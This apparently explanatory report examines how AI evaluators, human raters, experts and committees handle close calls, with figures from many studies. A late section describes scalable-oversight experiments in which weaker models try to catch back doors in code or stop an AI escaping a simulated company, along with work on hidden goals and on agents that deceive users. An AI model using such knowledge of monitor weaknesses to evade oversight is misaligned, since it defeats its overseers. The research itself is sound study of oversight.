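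Checking the advisers' confidence would not have caught these errors either. Under the researchers' scoring, a high-confidence answer gets 0.06 if it is right and 0.56 if it is wrong. When advisers kept or adopted a wrong answer, their average scores were between 0.41 and 0.55, so they had high confidence at least half the time.

In preference comparisons, two advisers may also disagree over a near-tie or a matter of taste without either being wrong, so the company would still need to ask what they disagree about.

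### Is the next evaluator better on the cases it receives?

GPT-6 was much better than Jev on JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons in which one answer is objectively right. Li and colleagues report that GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found much less benefit on a different task. AI judges assessed how well essays, chatbot answers and dialogues met written criteria, and the researchers compared 5,003 of these judgments with human ratings. Escalating from Jev to another AI judge beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the best thresholds chosen in hindsight. When Jev was most confident but wrong, the other judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Neither more reasoning nor more expensive models changed the conclusion.

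The nature of the tasks probably explains most of the difference. A judge that reasons for longer can work out whether a program is correct, but not how strictly a group of raters marked. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and the other AI judges gave lower marks on average than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch think unstated marking conventions could explain this. Giving the judge a few marked examples might help more on those sets than using a stronger judge.

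People also find the escalated cases hard. Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each comparison in a sample. On average, 90% of raters sided with the majority when the method accepted an AI verdict, and 82% did when it accepted none. Random choices would have averaged 69% to 75%, because even random votes usually produce a majority. So the raters agreed only moderately more than chance on the escalated cases.

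A member of Li and colleagues' team re-examined cases where Jev and GPT-6 had disagreed, without seeing the labels or the AI verdicts. Of the 69 disputed JudgeBench comparisons, the reviewer could not decide 11 and agreed with GPT-6 on 57 of the other 58. A human check after GPT-6 would therefore have changed almost none of its verdicts on these cases. Of 29 disputes over ordinary preferences, the reviewer could not decide 7, agreed with GPT-6 on 17 and agreed with Jev on 5, so a human check had more to add there.

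*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) shows the same overlap in difficulty on 100 cases. AI judges contradicted the human consensus on 4% to 10% of the 79 cases where the annotators were confident, and on 24% to 48% of the 21 where they were unsure. Some of the disagreements on those 21 cases may be the annotators' errors.

None of this shows how a specialist would do. The company could find out by giving the same 50 escalated comparisons to two experts separately. If each is right with probability a and they err independently, they will agree with probability

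a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement on 82% of the cases suggests that each expert is right 90% of the time, and agreement on 58% suggests 70%. At 50% agreement, both may be guessing. The test is rough, since with 50 cases the agreement rate has a standard error of up to 7 points. It also overestimates the accuracy of experts who share a mistaken belief, because they will agree even when both are wrong.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

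Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure it isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show that such answers are enough to estimate an AI system's accuracy.

Suppose each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialty. For each question, the company picks one specialist at random and asks whether the right answer is the one in their field. A "no" rules out one option. Among the questions with a "no", let q be the share on which the AI avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. Then an unbiased estimate is

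accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

If there are four options and 300 questions with a "no", and the AI chose the ruled-out option on 24 of them, then q is 0.92 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 76%. The formula works because a "no" rules out one of the three wrong options at random, so a wrong AI answer has a one-in-three chance of being exposed. If specialists expose errors on 8% of the questions, the AI must be wrong on about 24%.

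The estimate is less precise than one from full answers. Its standard error is 4.7 points, compared with 2.5 for 300 questions with known answers. The company would need about 1,090 "no" answers to bring the error down to 2.5. With 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time, the company would need 71 times as many "no" answers as full answers for the same precision.

Specialists' mistakes can also greatly affect the estimate. If 3% of the "no" answers in the example had wrongly ruled out the right option, the estimate would fall from 76% to about 70%. Yin and colleagues generated their specialists' answers from known solutions, so their experiments confirm the formula but don't test how reliably a cardiologist can rule out heart disease.

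This method suits evaluation better than correction, because ruling out one of four answers leaves three and so rarely settles the case. It also adds nothing when there are only two answers, since ruling one out is the same as choosing the other.

### When escalation is wasted

A better evaluator can't correct an error they share with the first one, so the company should choose the next evaluator for different sources of knowledge as well as for higher average accuracy.

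A judge may also lack the information that decides the case. In one test, *What Can't Jev Decide?* asked AI judges about the final state of a system and sometimes gave them an out-of-date summary. Jev's confidence predicted its own mistakes with an AUROC of 0.83, but the AUROC was only 0.53 for mistakes the summary caused, where 0.5 is chance. For 7 of 11 models, confidence predicted the summary-caused mistakes worse than chance. An expert who reads only the same summary will probably make the same mistake, and fetching the current record would cost far less than an hour of the expert's time.

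When a case involves a question of value, an expert can settle the facts but not what should be done. For example, a vet can say how a punishment affects a dog, but has no special authority on whether the chatbot should describe it to an owner who asks.

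## Do more raters, time and discussion settle close calls?

If a vet can't decide whether a chatbot should describe a punishment to a dog owner, or two experts disagree about a proof, the company could ask twenty more people, give them an hour each, or have them discuss it. This extra effort helps most when the question has a right answer and people make independent mistakes about it. Many close calls fail at least one of these conditions.

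### What a larger majority is worth

Adding votes makes a majority more reliable only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters accepted about 65% of the wrong answers from a model trained on human approval. If 17 independent raters each had a 65% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, their majority would accept it about 90% of the time. With 101 raters, the chance would be 99.9%.

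Votes also lose value when raters make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between two raters' errors across many cases, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. Then n raters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula compares how much the average vote varies. Separate errors partly cancel in an average, but shared errors don't.

The company needed about 270 votes for a 95% chance of a correct majority when each reviewer was right 55% of the time. If ρ is 0.1, those 270 votes are equivalent to only about 10 independent ones, and the same bell-curve approximation gives a 62% chance. More votes would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent votes never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

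Raters' errors can correlate even when the raters don't influence each other. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on half of the close cases and 40% of the time on the other half, where the wrong answer is more tempting. Their average accuracy is 55%, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.09. A majority vote of 270 raters will get nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, so its accuracy will be about 50%, lower than a single rater's.

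A correlation near 0.1 is realistic for people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used sentence pairs that had each been labelled by 100 people, who said, for example, whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. Ten human labels were worth roughly four to six independent ones, which implies a correlation between 0.08 and 0.16.

AI judges did much worse. Nine models from seven developers provided the equivalent of only 2.18 independent votes on the main dataset, with an average correlation of 0.39. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

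All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges of the same ability would almost never all be wrong on the same item. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the human majority, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority views. But the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

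Larger or more varied panels don't solve the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 AI judges were worth only about two independent votes when each verdict was either right or wrong. The panel was slightly more useful for estimating how human opinion divides, but four randomly chosen people would have given a better estimate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

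### Raters who disagree for good reasons

Even independent votes can't settle a case in which raters want different things. Zhang and colleagues found that such cases are common in the data that developers use to train chatbots. They studied MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs of answers and four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five raters per pair. They called a pair divided if raters preferred different answers, unless every preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

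The researchers then sorted samples of the divided pairs by hand. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
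| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

(The table leaves out two causes that each account for 5% or less.)

Errors are the only cause of disagreement that a more careful reviewer would clearly help with, and they affected between a seventh and a quarter of the divided pairs. Sorting the disagreements by cause required judgment, and the researchers agreed with each other only moderately well.

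Scores from standard reward models do not reveal these disagreements. If a model scored the two answers closer together when raters were divided than when they agreed, the margin could be used to identify divided pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested this on six models that give each answer a single score. The AUROC for separating divided pairs from agreed ones was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. On MultiPref, an AI judge named a winner about equally often in both groups, in 73.8% of divided pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones.

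So a company that reviews the pairs its reward model scores most closely won't find most of the cases that divide its users. Many of those cases will be pairs the model scores confidently, where it has learned one group's taste as if everyone shared it. To find them, the company has to collect several votes on each pair, at least for a sample.

Raters may split without having conflicting preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some raters' answers express a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on how the question is asked, and some none at all. A rater who has to choose between two descriptions of the same treaty will pick one, but may have had no preference beforehand. Collecting more such votes would measure the effect of the question's wording as much as the raters' opinions.

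### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees to test how much a careful group judgment depends on who is in the group. Each committee had several expert reviewers and a more senior area chair, who considered the authors' replies before recommending a decision.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the two committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers (25.9%) in 2014. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, and the other accepted only half of those. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found nearly the same rate in 2021, with disagreement on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%).

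These figures need a baseline, because two committees that reject most papers will often agree by luck. In 2021, they accepted 22.7% on average. If each had accepted that share at random, they would have disagreed on

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%

of the papers. Expert review therefore removed only about a third of the disagreement that pure chance would have produced.

Many of the disagreements concerned borderline papers. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go the other way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a marked decision as consistent with the neighbouring one, disagreement fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. They also showed senior committee members both sets of reviews for papers with conflicting decisions. In 48% of the answers, the respondent said the paper could have gone either way and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee,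 and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. The answers covered only 99 of the 203 papers, and respondents may have been reluctant to change their minds after making a decision.

But the second committee sometimes found a serious problem that the first had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. The conference accepted every paper that either committee recommended, except for four in which somebody found a fatal flaw. Tossing a coin whenever the committees disagreed would have ignored those flaws. It makes more sense to ask first whether either side has found a specific fact that the other can check.

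More reviewers would probably make decisions somewhat more consistent. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used nine years of public ICLR scores to estimate how often two committees would disagree about a paper. With two reviewers per paper, they would disagree on 23–30% of papers, depending on the year. With the actual number, typically four, the estimate was 20–25%. That is a small improvement for twice the work, and both estimates may be too low, because the method predicted less disagreement than NeurIPS found in 2021.

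Greater consistency also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by how many references each paper had. *APRES* (2026) reports that AI review committees can agree with each other significantly more than human ones. If the AI committees' members share errors, as Kohli's judges did, we would expect the committees to agree whether or not their decisions were good.

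### Does discussion help?

Discussion can make the members of a group agree without bringing them closer to what another group would decide. At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers talked, and 0.586 afterwards. Discussion seems to have more effect on agreement within a committee. Huang cites an ICLR study in which the spread of reviewers' scores for the same paper fell by about 9–10% after the authors replied. In the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, group discussion likewise raised confidence without significantly changing accuracy.

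When five reviewers come to agree after a discussion, a company therefore can't count their verdicts as five independent votes. As with AI advisers, it should record each verdict before anyone talks, then check whether any reviewers who changed their minds did so because of a new fact.

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues had online workers discuss an objective task and a subjective one. Discussion could improve accuracy, but whether it settled a case depended on how much the workers disagreed at first, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they discussed it.

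*Judgment Sieve* (2023) uses this idea to direct effort more selectively. It first measures whether a case is uncertain because individual raters find it ambiguous or because they disagree with each other. It then gives raters either more context or a chance to deliberate. Among the most uncertain tenth of cases, ambiguity fell by 21.4% for ratings of word similarity and 25.7% for ratings of comment toxicity. Disagreement fell by 22.2% for word similarity and 11.2% for toxicity. Most of the disagreement remained, particularly about toxicity, where people's values probably matter more.

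### Spending longer on nearly equal options

Chabris and colleagues had argued that people may be right to spend more time on close choices, but they didn't test whether the extra time was worthwhile. A later laboratory experiment, published in 2016, tested this with choices in which the reward for picking the better option shrank as the options became more alike. People spent too long on choices where the options differed little and didn't respond to incentives to save their time for choices where the options differed a lot. When the experimenters cut off decisions that took too long, people allocated their time better.

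Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) found that slower choices were less often correct in their data, but warn that this isn't evidence that thinking longer causes errors. Difficult choices can both take longer and produce more errors.

A slow decision may still be a sign that the reviewer has found few reasons to prefer either option. In *The Fewer Reasons, the More You Like It!*, people compared images and gave reasons for their choices. When they took longer, they tended to give fewer positive reasons for the image they chose. A reviewer who has spent ten minutes on two treaty answers and can't name anything one does better than the other should probably stop.

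The same limit would be harmful for a mathematical proof, where a reviewer might find a sign error in the eleventh minute. The company could set a short limit for everyday chatbot answers and let reviewers ask for more time if they can name something specific they still need to check.

### Close matches can inflate apparent reliability

Examiners have already tried concentrating on close cases when ranking essays. In comparative judgement, judges see two essays at a time and pick the better one, and a statistical model turns their choices into scores. The adaptive version pairs essays with similar current scores, which resembles uncertainty sampling. Its supporters reported very high reliability, meaning that nearly all the variation in scores seemed to reflect real differences between essays.

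That reliability was inflated. Simulations in *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* gave values above 0.8, where 1 is perfect, even when the judgments were random.

For example, suppose judges compare 16 equally good essays by tossing coins. After four rounds, one essay might have four wins and another none. If the pairs were random, the model would count the four wins as victories over ordinary essays and raise the winner's score modestly. With adaptive pairing, the lucky essay met others that had also been winning, so the model counts its wins as victories over strong opponents and raises its score further. The scores spread out, and the reliability statistic counts the spread as real differences in quality.

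*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) found the same inflation with real English essays. Adaptive pairing gave a reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.82 when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other. A separate study without adaptive pairing had a reliability of 0.70, but its scores matched the principal examiner's marks slightly better.

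Requiring higher reliability wouldn't fix this. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. Random judgments passed even the 0.8 threshold in the simulations. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), one company made its pairing less adaptive because of such concerns, and the largest platform stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* reports that the team behind the original software also developed a modified algorithm.

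A company that ranks chatbots mainly through close matches could make the same mistake. It should leave some randomly chosen pairs out when it calculates the scores, then test how well the scores predict the winners of those pairs.

### Options that a small improvement can't separate

Suppose a user asks for a speech for her father's funeral and gets two drafts, one funny and one solemn. After careful thought, she prefers neither. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that in some cases like this, neither option is better than the other, but they aren't equally good either.

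She argues that if the two drafts were exactly equal, a small improvement to the funny one, such as fixing a clumsy sentence, would make it better than the solemn one. But the user may find the improved draft clearly better than the old funny one and still not better than the solemn one, in which case the original drafts weren't equal.

Chang argues that two things can be comparable even when neither is better than the other and they aren't equal. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad painter, so those two can be compared. We can also imagine a series of painters from the bad one up to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. It would be strange if one of those small steps made comparison with Mozart impossible. Chang therefore concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable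 too, and she calls this fourth relation being on a par.

One reply is that the user just doesn't know which draft is better. If her best guess at the difference is m = 0 and her uncertainty is s = 1, an improvement of 0.1 raises her confidence in the funny draft only from 50% to 54%, so she still hesitates. Chang answers that people can hesitate in the same way even when there seems to be nothing left to find out, for example when they have tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and ask which tastes better to them.

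Others, including the philosopher John Broome, attribute the deadlock to vagueness. "Better" may have no sharp boundary, just as no exact number of hairs separates a bald man from one who isn't. It would then be neither true nor false that the funny draft is better. Chang replies that we can decide arbitrarily whether a borderline man counts as bald without leaving anything important unresolved, but an arbitrary choice between two careers or two ways to mourn a father does seem to leave something unresolved.

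The company doesn't need to decide whether a close call reflects parity or vagueness, because adding reviewers wouldn't produce a winner either way. Adding reviewers might produce one if the problem is ignorance, so the company needs to know whether anyone can name a fact that would change the verdict.

The company can also test whether a split vote is an ordinary near-tie by slightly improving one draft. Suppose raters split evenly between the two original drafts, but 80% prefer the improved funny draft to the original funny one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two original drafts have the same score, so 80% should also prefer the improved draft to the solemn one. If only 52% do, a single score for each draft can't explain the votes. The drafts might be on a par, or half of the raters might strongly prefer humour and half solemnity. To find out which, the company would have to ask the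 same people to compare all three pairs and say how strong each preference is.

### What to do with an unsettled case

The simplest option is to record the split. If a share q of raters prefers answer A and a reward model gives A a probability P of winning, the usual training loss is

loss = −q × log(P) − (1 − q) × log(1 − P)

The loss is smallest when P equals q. If A gets six votes out of ten, the model learns a probability of 60%, or a margin of about 0.4. If the company records only that A won, q becomes 1 and the loss keeps falling as P approaches 100%, so the model learns to be certain even though the raters were divided.

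*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports this kind of overconfidence in a small language model trained on majority labels to separate hateful posts from merely offensive ones. The evidence covers one dataset, and the paper only hypothesizes that the result extends to reward models. It also notes that a two-to-one split may mean one rater misread the post.

Raters should be able to record a tie and say how strong their preference is, because a 50% vote share can mean either that nobody cares which answer wins or that each answer has passionate supporters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends keeping every rater's label so that later models can learn the whole range of views.

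Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on such information. Some predicted an average score for each answer and how much raters' scores would vary around it. Others predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5. The best versions predicted which answer people preferred about as well as ordinary reward models did, and were better at identifying divided pairs, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.65 compared with less than 0.5. That is still too low to find most divided pairs without many false alarms.

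When a whole class of cases is unsettled, it may be better to clarify the rule. Reviewers at NeurIPS 2021 could flag papers for ethical concerns, but many were unsure which papers to flag. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. Adding a third committee would not have made the instruction clearer. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) proposes finding the boundary cases and telling raters how to label them. Once the company decides whether its chatbot may describe physical punishment for pets, raters can apply the decision to hundreds of similar questions.

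No set of rules will cover everything. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) describes earlier work showing that better guidelines and quality control couldn't simply resolve ambiguous cases. A rule can also make raters agree by ignoring a real difference in values. If the company tells all raters to prefer short answers, their votes on the two necklace answers will match, but users will still want different lengths.

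If somebody must choose and no reason favours either option, the company can draw lots, as some research funders already do. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panels can't separate applications near the funding line. The Health Research Council of New Zealand awards its Explorer grants at random among proposals that reviewers have found to meet its criteria. Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants for those grants and reported in 2020 that most respondents found the lottery acceptable, but fewer than half supported one for other kinds of grant.

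The case for lotteries rests on how little reviewers can tell about the strongest proposals, since applicants' approval doesn't show that lotteries fund better research. Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 NeurIPS scores with citations seven years later. Scores and citations were correlated among rejected papers, but not among the 414 accepted ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and any correlation is harder to detect among papers that all scored well. Still, the result supports having reviewers remove weak candidates without ranking the rest very finely.

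Choosing at random works much better for two equally good descriptions of a treaty than for the question about punishing pets. If the company tossed a coin each time that question came up, its chatbot would describe the punishment to some owners and refuse others for no reason. The company should also mark any label decided by a coin toss, because otherwise the label will count as somebody's preference in later training.

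## Does the case for reviewing close calls grow as AI passes human skill?

If two descriptions of a treaty are equally good, a coin toss can settle the choice between them. As chatbots improve, more pairs of answers look equally good to the people comparing them, so a rule that sends close cases to people will send more of them. The case for human review grows stronger when the question is what people want, but weakens when the question has a right answer that the AI has become more likely than people to find.

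### Why more comparisons look close

Suppose a chatbot gets one treaty date in five wrong. If it answers each question twice and its errors are independent, exactly one answer will be wrong in 32% of pairs, and a rater who knows the date can easily pick the right one. For a chatbot that gets one date in 100 wrong, that share falls to 2%. In nearly all its other pairs, both dates are right and the answers differ only in qualities such as length, tone and emphasis.

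Those differences then determine most of what a reward model learns, so an AI judge's slight preference for long answers could make the next chatbot long-winded. This is a good reason to keep asking people to judge close pairs after the obvious mistakes are gone. But a sample of such pairs would be enough to show that users prefer shorter answers.

People find close comparisons harder. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared experts' preferences among six AI systems, several of them similar in quality. The experts agreed substantially more often when comparing only three systems, one good, one middling and one poor.

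However, people can have stable tastes about close pairs even when agreement between them is low. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared closely matched stories by leading models, with and without reasoning. One person favoured the reasoning models 70–80% of the time on most qualities, while another preferred their stories only 37% of the time overall. For six of the seven, overall preference closely followed at least one quality they had rated, which random answers would not produce.

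A pair can also look close because the remaining faults are too subtle for raters to notice. As an AI gets better at math, it makes fewer errors, but those errors may be in algebra that fewer people can follow.

### What a review is worth as the AI improves

Take 500 comparisons that people find hard, and suppose reviewers judge 70% of them correctly. The table shows what happens as the AI judge gets better at the same 500. The last column assumes that the reviewers and the AI make independent mistakes:

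| AI accuracy on the 500 | Change in right verdicts if people decide | Chance the AI is wrong when a reviewer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | +75 | 66% |
| 65% | +25 | 56% |
| 70% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | −50 | 37% |
| 90% | −100 | 21% |

Once the AI is right more than 70% of the time, letting people decide does harm, but their verdicts are still useful. When the AI is right 80% of the time, it is wrong in 37% of the cases where a reviewer disagrees with it and in only about 10% of those where the reviewer agrees. The company could call an expert when a reviewer disagrees, without letting the reviewer overrule the AI.

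In practice, the judge's 500 least certain verdicts will change as it improves. It will probably become able to settle the cases that people could also settle, leaving harder ones as its closest calls. A calibrated judge choosing between two answers is right only slightly more than half the time on its closest calls, however good it is overall. Reviewers who are right on 70% of those calls today might be right on only 55% of its successor's. Asking them would then bring almost no benefit, unless they have information the AI lacks, like the reviewer who has used a town's buses for years.

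Older experiments fit this pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Where people alone did better than the AI alone, the two together did better than either, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. Where the AI alone did better, the two together did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment, people identified 81% of bird images correctly, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 90%. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

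In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Some of the losses therefore came from people overruling good advice. Routing can prevent this by not sending people the cases where the AI is confident. But routing barely helped on Xu and colleagues' safety tasks, where GPT-5-mini was right on 69% of items and the human majority on 50%.

### When the human answer is the mistake

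A company can measure its reviewers' accuracy only by comparing their judgments with better answers, which become harder to find as AI passes human skill. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right without human hints, at an average cost of under $3 each.

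At first, Astra seemed to have got several more wrong. When the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Once the experts corrected these, Astra's answer turned out to be right in every case. A company that had trained a model on the original solutions would have penalized it for correct answers.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists examined questions from six published tests. On the three tests drawn from public sources, they traced 148 of 152 apparent AI errors to faulty questions, reference answers or grading, and the other four to the AI. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was P√6/18, which is the same quantity.

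They had picked questions that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong on every attempt, which are especially likely to have faulty reference answers, so most of the tests' questions may be sound. Even so, the model's score on one set written by experts rose from 47% to 79%, though the review left only 116 of the 202 questions.

As an AI gets more accurate, a larger share of its disagreements with human reference answers occur because the reference answer is wrong. Suppose 8% of the reference answers are wrong, and the AI's errors are independent of them. If the AI gets 20% of questions wrong, the reference answer alone is wrong in about a quarter of disagreements. If the AI gets 2% wrong, that share is about 80%.

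When a strong AI disagrees with an expert, someone should recheck both answers, even if both seemed sure. Checking disagreements still won't reveal an error the two share.

### Overseeing a more capable system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight weakens when the overseer is less capable than the system it oversees. They had language models play four games as overseers against opponents of varying ability. The overseer had to identify a hidden killer in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, spot a back door in a program, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company. They gave players Elo ratings, as in chess, which work like Bradley-Terry scores except that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins about 9% of the time. General ability helped more in some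 roles than in others. More capable models judged debates better but were no more successful as debaters. In the back-door game, ability helped the attacker more, mainly because more capable models were more likely to write a back door that worked, though they were no better at hiding it.

Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen with a 400-point gap in general ability, as rated on a public site where people compare chatbots. They let oversight proceed in stages, so that a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage must succeed, and four stages that each have an 80% chance of success would all succeed only 41% of the time.

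With the best number of stages, oversight succeeded 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 10.0% in the back-door game and 9.4% in the escape game. In debate it succeeded 51.7% of the time, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success rates fell as the gap grew, with debate levelling off at about 50%.

These percentages may be weak evidence about human reviewers, because both sides were language models, the researchers instructed one of them to deceive, and the games were much simpler than real oversight. None of the games compared close cases with clear ones. But the games show why a debate that helps a weaker judge today may not help once the gap in ability has grown, as it will if AI improves while people's abilities stay the same.

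Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, discuss work that is even harder to oversee, in which AI systems would do the research used to decide whether the next AI is safe to release. Some of that research, such as proving a theorem, has clear standards of success. Other parts depend on judgments that people get systematically wrong and that nobody can safely test by releasing the AI.

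Dividing such a question into smaller ones may not remove the need for judgment. If researchers trained one model to deceive and found a way to detect the deception, someone would still have to decide how much that reveals about a model nobody trained to deceive. Experts could read all the evidence and disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing the question is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true.

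If developers use human approval to train AI systems that do research, the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. A rule that identifies close calls by looking for reviewers' doubts won't find these errors.

Errors can also be correlated across research papers. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new model has no hidden goal, and the chance of a hidden goal was 20% beforehand. Each paper had a 95% chance of reaching that result if the model has no hidden goal and a 50% chance if it has one. If the papers' errors are independent, the ten papers reduce the chance of a hidden goal from 20% to 0.04%. If the papers share an assumption that makes them all right or all wrong together, they provide only as much evidence as one paper and reduce the chance to about 12%.

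A reviewer who checks the least convincing of the ten papers may find nothing wrong with it. It would be better to use that time to check the assumption all ten share, even if no evaluator has marked it as doubtful. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, but the shared errors of Kohli's nine AI judges make that argument more plausible.

### What a computer can check

For some outputs, a computer can replace the human comparison. Authors can write a proof in the formal language of a program such as Lean, which checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If one proof passes and the other contains an invalid step, the choice isn't close, even for a reader who can't follow either. This already works for very hard mathematics. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem among those that AI agents have solved, and OpenAI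 released a formal proof with its solution.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. "Every number that is both greater than 2 and less than 2 is prime" is true, because there are no such numbers, and Lean would accept a proof of it. But reading a statement usually takes much less time than reading its proof.

*FormalJudge* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that deceive their users. A language model extracts simple facts from a record of what the agent did, and a logic program works out what follows from them. The method's accuracy stayed above 90% for agents of every size tested, up to 72 billion parameters, even when the model extracting the facts had only 7 billion. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents grew. The method still depends on the extracted facts, since valid reasoning from a false fact can lead to a false conclusion.

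Once a computer has verified which proofs are valid, people can compare them on other qualities. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), two annotators compared solutions on five qualities, including conciseness. They often reached the same verdict independently, and when two solutions were similar on a quality, both tended to record a tie.

### What people want

No program can prove that a chatbot should give short answers, or that it should refuse to describe physical punishment for pets. An AI might learn to predict what people would say about these questions, perhaps better than any single rater could. But its predictions are right only if they match what people want, which can change. So the company has to keep asking some of them, including about cases where the AI predicts the answer with high confidence.

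Oversight can't rely on agreement among several AI judges. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that two models from 2026 agreed with each other about three times as much as two from 2024 did (0.178 against 0.056 on the paper's scale). No model's agreement with human readers was above 0.047, which is close to the readers' agreement with one another (0.040). The best models may therefore match a typical reader as well as another reader would, but a panel of them would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among readers.

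### Paying people to look for rare mistakes

Human review also works only if reviewers pay attention, and they have little reason to when the AI is reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox in research described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

Suppose a careful check takes effort that a reviewer values at $2.50 and always finds an error if there is one. The company pays a reward R for each final verdict that is right. A reviewer who approves everything earns R whenever the AI is right, so checking adds to their pay only when the AI is wrong. If that happens in a share p of cases, checking is worthwhile only if

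R × p ≥ $2.50, or R ≥ $2.50/p

The reward must be at least $25 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $250 if it is wrong 1%, and $2,500 if it is wrong 0.1%. The company would pay it for almost every verdict, including all those the AI got right by itself. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a company might rationally stop checking, delay using the AI, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

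Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any payment rule based only on whether final answers are right, however elaborate, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

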